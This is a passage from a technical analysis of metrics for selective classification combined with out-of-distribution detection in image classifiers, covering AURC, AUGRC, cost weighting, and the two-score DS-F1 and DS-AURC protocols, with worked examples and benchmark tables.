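The parameter a is set to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average S₂, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on softmax confidence. For an input whose S₂ is six standard deviations below the average, the factor is about 21. A prediction on that input with a softmax confidence of 0.99 ranks level with a prediction at about 0.80 on an input with an average S₂.

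When SIRC uses ViM's feature residual as S₂, it raises the average AUROC for novel inputs from 0.910 to 0.926. Xia and Bouganis report that it loses less than 0.002 on errors, so SIRC should beat softmax whenever more than about 2.4% of inputs are novel. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because nearly two thirds of the gain comes from the random-noise images. On the closely related ImageNet classes, this version of SIRC is very slightly worse than softmax.

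### Scores set mostly by the size of the test set

Even with the errors removed, the mix of familiar and novel images strongly affects the level of AURC and AUGRC. Jaeger and colleagues used the full test set of each novel collection, so the SVHN test contains 26,032 novel images and the TinyImageNet test contains 10,000. The small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 classifies about 8,490 of the 9,000 familiar images correctly, and these remain in both tests.

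| CIFAR-10 network with softmax | SVHN as novel | TinyImageNet as novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel images | 26,032 | 10,000 |
| Correct predictions as a share of the test | 24.6% | 45.9% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.958 | 0.969 |
| Best possible AURC × 1000 | 409 | 183 |
| Observed AURC × 1000 | 429 | 198 |
| Best possible AUGRC × 1000 | 284 | 146 |
| Observed AUGRC × 1000 | 291 | 154 |

The best possible AURC and AUGRC depend only on the share of correct predictions. For SVHN, where that share is 0.246, the optimal AURC is 0.754 + 0.246 · ln(0.246), or 0.409, and the optimal AUGRC is ½ · 0.754², or 0.284. A perfect confidence score could therefore lower AURC only from 0.429 to 0.409. It could lower AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, from 0.291 to 0.284.

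Softmax has more than twice the AURC on SVHN that it has on TinyImageNet, but 226 of the 231 points of difference come from the different mix of inputs. The difference is therefore almost no evidence of which images are harder to reject. If the SVHN test had used 10,000 images with the same failure AUROC, its AUGRC × 1000 would have been about 157 instead of 291, close to the 154 for TinyImageNet.

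The large fixed part also makes differences between methods look smaller than they are, as in the CIFAR test by Kim and colleagues. With CIFAR-100 as the novel collection, AUGRC × 1000 is 166 for softmax and 163 for the maximum logit, a difference of only 2%. But the best possible value is again about 146, so the part due to bad ranking falls from 20 to 17, or by about 15%. Readers need to know the best possible value for a test to interpret percentage differences in AURC or AUGRC.

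Changing the number of novel images in these tests can't change the ranking of one classifier's confidence scores by AUGRC, because each score's failure AUROC stays the same. It can change their ranking by AURC if the curves cross, because a different share of failures changes the selective risk at every coverage.

### When one failure costs more than the other

The metrics so far count every accepted failure equally. But confusing two similar diseases that have the same treatment may do little harm, while calling an unknown disease "healthy" may be fatal. In other applications, misclassifying a known input may be worse than accepting a novel one.

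Xia and Bouganis give an accepted error a loss of β, an accepted novel input a loss of 1 − β, and a correct prediction no loss. Their selective risk is the average loss over accepted inputs:

cost-weighted selective risk = [β · accepted errors + (1 − β) · accepted novel inputs] ÷ accepted inputs

At β = ½ this is half the ordinary selective risk, so the ranking of methods doesn't change. The comparison depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a single parameter is enough.

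In the twenty-input example, methods A and B each accept two failures at 45% coverage, so the ordinary selective risk is 2/9 for both. A accepts one error and one novel input, while B accepts two errors. If an accepted novel input costs four times as much as an error (β = 0.2), the weighted risk is 0.11 for A and 0.04 for B. If the costs are reversed, the weighted risk is 0.11 for A and 0.18 for B.

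Costs can enter AUGRC too. The definition of generalized risk by Traub and colleagues allows any non-negative error function, so we can replace the usual 1 for a failure with a cost c_M for an error and c_O for a novel input. At each threshold, the generalized risk is then the total cost of the accepted failures divided by the number of all inputs. Averaging over coverages gives:

cost-weighted AUGRC = c_M · q_M · P(M above any) + c_O · q_O · P(O above any)

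Here q_M and q_O are the shares of errors and novel inputs in the whole test set, and "any" means a second input drawn at random from it. With q_C as the share of correct predictions, the first probability is:

P(M above any) = q_C · [1 − P(C above M)] + ½ · q_M + q_O · P(M above O)

The second has the same form with M and O exchanged. For A and B, the results are:

- A: 0.0375 · c_M + 0.1525 · c_O
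- B: 0.0600 · c_M + 0.1500 · c_O

When both costs are 1, these values are 0.19 and 0.21, as before. B becomes the better method only if accepting a novel input costs more than nine times as much as accepting an error.

When misclassified and novel inputs have different costs, the expected cost depends on P(M above O), which a pooled failure score ignores. The full formula multiplies this probability by (c_M − c_O) · q_M · q_O, which is zero when the costs are equal. If novel inputs cost more, a score that ranks errors above them reduces the expected cost because it lets the less costly failures through first. Outlier AUROC also increases with this ordering, but it does so whatever the costs are. The short AUGRC formula, which needs only accuracy and failure AUROC, does not apply when costs are unequal, so a benchmark must also report P(M above O) if readers are to apply their own costs.

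### Cost and frequency together

If we weight each failure in the pooled AUROC by its cost, the balance between misclassified and novel inputs depends on the cost of each kind multiplied by its frequency. Suppose 50% of the inputs in a test are novel, but only 5% will be in use. The odds of a novel input are then 1 to 1 in the test and 1 to 19 in use. Choosing a method by that test therefore treats accepting a novel input as 19 times as costly as accepting a misclassified one, a ratio the designer might agree with but probably hasn't considered.

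Selective risk doesn't allow such an exact exchange. Additional novel inputs also change how many inputs the system accepts, and a higher cost doesn't.

Xia and Bouganis point out that a user can choose the relative cost freely but has no control over the share of novel inputs, and usually knows little about it. The cost can also be hard to state, because a single value for all errors treats confusing two harmless skin marks the same as missing a melanoma. The error function in generalized risk can assign a cost to each input, which solves this in principle if someone can supply the costs.

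Chow's rule shows how costs and frequencies affect a single decision. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right if the input is familiar, and let n be the probability that the input is novel. Answering has an expected cost of:

(1 − n) · (1 − p) · c_M + n · c_O

The system should refuse if the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of a refusal. Suppose a refusal costs 0.2, the input has probability n = 0.04 of being novel, and the classifier has probability p = 0.9 of being correct if the input is not novel. If a misclassification and an accepted novel input each cost 1, answering has an expected cost of 0.136, so the system should answer. If an accepted novel input costs 10, the expected cost is 0.496, and the system should refuse. It should also refuse if both failures cost 1 but the odds that the input is novel increase tenfold, because n rises to 0.29 and the expected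 cost to 0.36.

A softmax score is a rough guide to p and an outlier score is a rough guide to n, but neither alone determines the expected cost. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) makes a related formal argument that simply reusing existing scores from selective classification or out-of-distribution detection may be inadequate for the joint task. It describes earlier techniques for that task as heuristic. Its proposed estimators generalize existing approaches from both fields, and their reported results are competitive with each field's baselines.

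### Do the two failures need different responses?

One objection to pooling is that the two failures call for different actions. If a picture is ambiguous between two known classes, a sharper picture or a second reader may settle the question. If it shows a new class, neither will help the classifier, and someone may need to add the class and retrain the model. A hospital that sends both cases to the same queue loses information it could have used to choose the right action.

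Research on uncertainty similarly distinguishes ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). Researchers commonly argue that a system should separate the two at prediction time.

Xia and Bouganis reply that confusing errors with novel inputs may not matter for selective classification, since the system should reject both and the user gets a wrong answer if it accepts either. This is a good argument about when to answer, but it doesn't cover what happens after a rejection. A pooled metric doesn't measure whether the system sends each rejected case to the right person.

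Existing scores may not offer much of this information. In tests by Cen and colleagues, softmax gave errors and novel inputs similar scores, and the uncertainty measures in FD-Shifts did not reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The objection is therefore a reason to test sorting rejected cases as a separate task, but it doesn't justify rewarding a score for accepting errors.

### What a benchmark can report

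Reporting results separately for each source of failure lets readers choose the mix. If the benchmark also gives the accuracy, readers can calculate the pooled failure AUROC and AUGRC for any novel share, though not the pooled AURC. Xia and Bouganis report their results this way, which made the calculations above possible. But separate results don't give a single overall ranking, and readers may average them without noticing that they are also choosing a mix when they do.

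A benchmark that fixes and states the share of novel inputs gives each method one score and produces one ranking. If several benchmarks used the same share, their scores would also be easier to compare, though the classifier's accuracy would still affect them. The designer can reach the chosen share by giving each novel image a smaller weight instead of discarding images. But any fixed share is partly arbitrary, and a method tuned for 50% novel inputs may be a bad choice at 2%.

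Plotting the pooled score against the share of novel inputs shows where the ranking changes. This requires no more runs of the network, since the same confidence scores can be reweighted for each share. For the cost-weighted pooled AUROC, the same curve can also cover different costs. A reader who weights novel inputs five times as heavily as errors multiplies the odds of a novel input by five and reads the curve at the resulting share. The curve is probably the most informative choice when two methods each lead on one kind of failure. If one method leads on both, the curve adds little to the separate results.

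All three approaches still depend on which novel inputs the designer includes. On the ResNet-50 from Xia and Bouganis, energy overtakes softmax at a novel share of about 39% when the novel inputs are textures. When they are wildlife photographs from iNaturalist or the closely related ImageNet classes, softmax beats energy on both kinds of failure, and therefore at every share. ViM overtakes softmax at a share of about 15% when the novel inputs are random noise, but never does on the iNaturalist or ImageNet collections. A curve averaged over all nine collections would hide these differences, so a benchmark should include a separate curve for each.

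## Protocols with two scores and two thresholds

The protocols described so far give each input one confidence score and reject the lowest-scoring inputs. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to detect both errors and novel inputs with a single score, and propose evaluating classifiers with two. The novelty score should be high for familiar inputs, and the correctness score should be high for correct predictions. The system answers only if both scores reach their thresholds. Accepted errors and accepted novel inputs still count equally as failures.

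### DS-F1 on eight inputs

For each pair of thresholds, Li and colleagues count three quantities:

- True accepts (TA): familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.
- False accepts (FA): accepted novel inputs and accepted errors.
- False rejects (FR): all other familiar inputs, whether the system rejects them or accepts them with the wrong class.

An accepted error is therefore both a false accept and a false reject. With these definitions, TA + FA is the number of accepted inputs and TA + FR is the number of familiar inputs. Precision is TA divided by the first total, and recall is TA divided by the second. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, simplifies to:

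F1 = 2 · TA ÷ (accepted inputs + familiar inputs)

DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. The next table has five familiar and three novel inputs with made-up scores.

| Input | Type | Correctness score | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Correct | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| b | Correct | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| c | Correct | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| d | Correct | 0.70 | 0.60 |
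| e | Misclassified | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| f | Novel | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| g | Novel | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| h | Novel | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Three settings for each threshold give nine F1 values:

| | No novelty threshold | Novelty ≥ 0.5 | Novelty ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correctness threshold | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Correctness ≥ 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Correctness ≥ 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Neither score alone can achieve a DS-F1 above 0.73. The correctness score lets through f and g because the network classifies them confidently, and the novelty score lets through e and h because they look familiar. Using both scores, with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5, the system accepts exactly the four correct predictions, and DS-F1 rises to 8/(4 + 5), or 0.89.

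The value is below 1, although no system could do better on these inputs, because the formula counts e as a false reject even though the system should reject it. DS-F1 therefore rises with classifier accuracy as well as with better detection. In general, a perfect detector reaches 2 · acc/(1 + acc), which is 0.87 for a classifier with 77% accuracy.

### DS-AURC and a different kind of coverage

DS-AURC covers the whole range of thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, such as a strict novelty threshold with a lax correctness threshold, or the reverse. Li and colleagues divide the range of coverage into narrow bins, keep the lowest selective risk in each bin, and take the area under the resulting curve.

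Li and colleagues define coverage as the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts. FD-Shifts computes coverage over all inputs, including novel ones, so its AURC values are not comparable with DS-AURC or with the single-score AURC they also report.

The new definition can also change which method scores better. In the earlier twenty-input example, method A has an AURC of 0.275 and method B 0.296. If we average the selective risk over only the steps at which one of the ten familiar inputs enters, A scores 0.123 and B 0.095, so B is now better. This average leaves out the ten steps at which novel inputs enter, which are half the steps in the ordinary average. B's main fault, ranking a correct prediction below all ten novel inputs, therefore affects only the last step.

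A receives the same penalty at the last step for ranking an error at the very bottom, where a failure detector should put it. Moving that error above the nine novel inputs just before it would lower A's value from 0.123 to 0.091 without changing its ordinary AURC. DS-AURC can therefore reward a method for ranking errors above novel inputs, the fault in outlier AUROC that pooling was supposed to remove. DS-F1 doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how many correct predictions and how many failures the system accepts.

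### Cross-entropy against CutMix

Li and colleagues motivate their metrics with two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other uses CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. The novel inputs are handwritten digits from MNIST. The correctness score is softmax confidence, and the novelty score is KLM, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

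CutMix had slightly higher accuracy and a higher outlier AUROC than cross-entropy, but a worse AURC on familiar images. Cross-entropy did better on the joint metrics, and the project page from Li and colleagues lists its DS-F1 as 0.565, against 0.539 for CutMix.

The table shows how much this result depends on the choice of scores. Its values are averages over three training runs, and "far" is the average over four datasets that look quite different from CIFAR-100, including MNIST.

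| | Cross-entropy | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| AURC × 1000, familiar images only | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| Outlier AUROC with softmax, far | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| DS-F1 with KLM, far | 0.571 | 0.559 |
| DS-AURC × 1000 with KLM, far | 351 | 391 |
| DS-F1 with KNN, far | 0.583 | 0.598 |
| DS-AURC × 1000 with KNN, far | 335 | 312 |

With softmax as the novelty score, cross-entropy also has the better outlier AUROC on far inputs, so there is no dilemma. CutMix does better on both joint metrics when the novelty score is KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, or OpenMax, an older method that reserves some probability for an unknown class. The joint metrics therefore rank a network together with a particular pair of scores, and anyone who claims that one network is more reliable needs to name the pair.

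KLM is also a fairly weak detector of MNIST. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an outlier AUROC of 0.742 for KLM and 0.792 for the energy score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The difference in AURC on familiar images is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over the three CutMix runs was 7.1, as large as the gap between the two networks.

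### What a second score adds

The main experiments use datasets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for novelty detection. For CIFAR-100, the near collections are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones are MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near collections are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain images from related classes, and the far ones are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O. Li and colleagues removed several thousand overlapping images from the CIFAR-100 tests.

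The table shows AURC × 1000 for a score on its own, then DS-AURC × 1000 with softmax as the correctness score. The CIFAR-100 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| ReAct | 213.5 → 199.6 | 336.0 → 331.4 | 290.8 → 239.3 | 131.9 → 93.4 |
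| KNN | 220.8 → 197.3 | 347.1 → 334.7 | 261.2 → 229.3 | 102.7 → 79.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 339.5 → 201.8 | 464.7 → 355.1 | 252.5 → 226.2 | 99.2 → 77.3 |
| Gram | 536.1 → 201.1 | 548.6 → 313.1 | 488.2 → 240.9 | 424.8 → 97.4 |
| SIRC | 198.5 → 196.5 | 349.5 → 348.5 | 264.1 → 241.1 | 118.8 → 98.1 |

ReAct limits unusually large activations inside the network before computing an energy score. Gram compares correlations among the network's features with the correlations seen in training. The version of SIRC shown here combines predictive entropy with the size of the feature vector.

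Adding the best second score lowers softmax's value by about 15% on the far CIFAR-100 collections and 21% on the far ImageNet ones, but by only 3% and 6% on the near collections. Gram is the worst score in the table when used alone, but the best partner for softmax on the far CIFAR-100 collections. A second score can rank ordinary images poorly and still help if its threshold removes only the strangest ones.

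Gram hardly helps on ImageNet, though, where Mahalanobis distance is the best partner. The reductions above use the best partner for each test, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which partner that is.

The improvement in DS-F1 is smaller. On the far collections, the best partner raises it from 0.570 to 0.592 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.791 to 0.796 for ImageNet. On the near collections, no partner adds more than 0.003. Most of the benefit therefore comes at coverages other than the one with the best F1.

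Li and colleagues note that the CIFAR-100 results are better on near collections than on far ones, and suggest that this agrees with earlier OpenOOD findings. The difference more likely comes from the mix of inputs, because some far collections are very large and more novel inputs raise the selective risk. The softmax outlier AUROC is nearly the same for both groups (0.808 near and 0.793 far).

Better training helped more than adding a second score on the near CIFAR-100 collections. SURE+, the training recipe in the same paper, mixes training images with each other and with textures, uses an optimizer that favors stable solutions, and averages the network's weights over training. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, it lowered DS-AURC × 1000 from 202 to 173 on near inputs and from 368 to 314 on far ones. Adding KNN as a second score lowered the far value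 further, to 253.

A second score can also help with near inputs if the network is good enough. When DINOv3, a large pretrained transformer, was fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way, adding ReAct reduced the near value from 168 to 146. SURE+ with ReAct reached 145. A network trained with PixMix, one of the components of SURE+, reached 140 with Mahalanobis distance, although Li and colleagues describe SURE+ as consistently best.

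### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Li and colleagues present the advantage of two scores over one as an experimental finding, but its direction follows from the definitions. If the novelty threshold is low enough to accept everything, only the correctness score matters, and the reverse is also true. The search over pairs therefore includes every single-score system, and the best pair can't do worse than the best single threshold:

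DS-F1 ≥ F1 and DS-AURC ≤ AURC

AURC is an upper bound on DS-AURC, as the proof in the paper's appendix shows. The paper's introduction incorrectly states that it is a lower bound. In practice, DS-AURC can slightly exceed AURC because the program tries only a finite grid of thresholds.

Only the size of the improvement is informative, and part of it may be chance. The program uses the test labels to choose, from many threshold pairs, the one with the lowest risk in each coverage bin. Even using softmax for both scores reduces the far CIFAR-100 value from 368.1 to 367.6, although the second copy adds no information. On ImageNet, energy, GradNorm and another version of SIRC give identical results when paired with softmax (240.78 near and 97.78 far). Improvements this small and uniform probably come from the search procedure. Pairing softmax with random numbers would show how much the search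 alone can reduce the value.

The paper does include one test with held-out thresholds. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for softmax and ReAct on validation images from CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel collection. They then applied the same thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images, with MNIST as the novel collection. The table gives F1 × 100.

| | Softmax only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
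| Validation images, best thresholds | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Test images, thresholds from validation | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test images, thresholds chosen on the test | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The middle row is the useful comparison because the definitions don't guarantee that two scores will perform better there. Two scores beat ReAct by 1.1 points and softmax by 1.6. This is evidence for the two-score system, though it comes from one pair of scores and one change of novel collection.

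The same experiment shows how much DS-F1 can overstate performance in practice. The reported DS-F1, with thresholds chosen on the test images, would be 31.9, but choosing them on the validation images gives 26.0. That is lower than either single score achieves with a threshold chosen on the test images. The best correctness threshold fell from 0.927 on the validation images to 0.371 on the test images when the novel inputs changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds chosen on held-out data may fail under a new shift, and suggest calibrating them with generated images.

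These F1 values are much lower than the 0.565 in the CutMix example, which also used MNIST. A larger share of novel images would lower F1, so the two tests may have used different shares.

DS-AURC has no similar check. One could choose a pair of thresholds for each coverage bin on validation data, fix the pairs, and then measure risk and coverage on new data. The comparison with single-score AURC would be fairer because DS-AURC could then turn out worse.

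Another table in the paper contains an apparent error. The system accepts an input only if both scores pass, so swapping the two scores' roles should change nothing. But when Li and colleagues swapped softmax and ViM, DS-F1 × 100 on near inputs fell from 67.5 to 47.3, and they concluded that ViM is unsuitable as a correctness score. Using ViM for both roles gives 47.2, although ViM alone has an F1 of 59.9 in the main results. The error may come from how the program selects thresholds for each role. The main results always use softmax as the correctness score and don't show discrepancies of this size.

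### Two scores in one ranking

Like FD-Shifts, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found many popular novelty-detection methods useless or harmful for predicting misclassification. This is a reason to use two sources of information, but a system can combine them before applying a threshold.

Any fixed pair of thresholds is equivalent to a single threshold on a combined score. To compute the combined score, we subtract each threshold from its score and take the smaller difference. An input passes both tests exactly when the combined score is at least zero. In the eight-input example, taking the smaller of the two original scores ranks all four correct predictions above all four failures, so one threshold gives the same F1 of 0.89.

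When a system with a single ranking raises its coverage, it keeps every input it had already accepted, whereas a system with two thresholds may drop some of them when it switches to a new pair. This freedom improves DS-AURC, but a system in use normally has only one pair at a time.

With two separate thresholds, an input just below one threshold is rejected even if its other score is excellent, whereas a combined score can let a strong score make up for a weak one. If all failures are equally bad, the ideal combined score is the probability that the prediction is right, given both scores. Ranking inputs by that probability gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage, with coverage counted over all inputs. Nobody knows this probability exactly, so in practice we have to compare how well different approximations work.

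SIRC, the combined score by Xia and Bouganis, has mixed results. On the near CIFAR-100 collections, its AURC × 1000 as a single ranking is 198.5, within about 1% of the best two-threshold result. On the far collections it does worse, at 349.5 compared with 313.1 for softmax and Gram. On ImageNet it does worse than softmax alone. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the second threshold, because SIRC uses different information from Gram or Mahalanobis distance and its rule is not reselected at each coverage. A direct test would use the same two scores in both kinds of system and tune both on held-out data.

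One model can also be trained to detect both errors and novel inputs. *RCL* (2024) reports that adding together the losses for the two tasks did not work because the goals conflicted. Training the network to detect errors first and novel inputs afterward reduced the conflict.

Separate thresholds have a practical advantage over a combined score because they show which test an input failed. That could help a hospital send each rejected scan to the right person, but DS-F1 and DS-AURC give the same credit for rejecting a failure regardless of which threshold rejected it.
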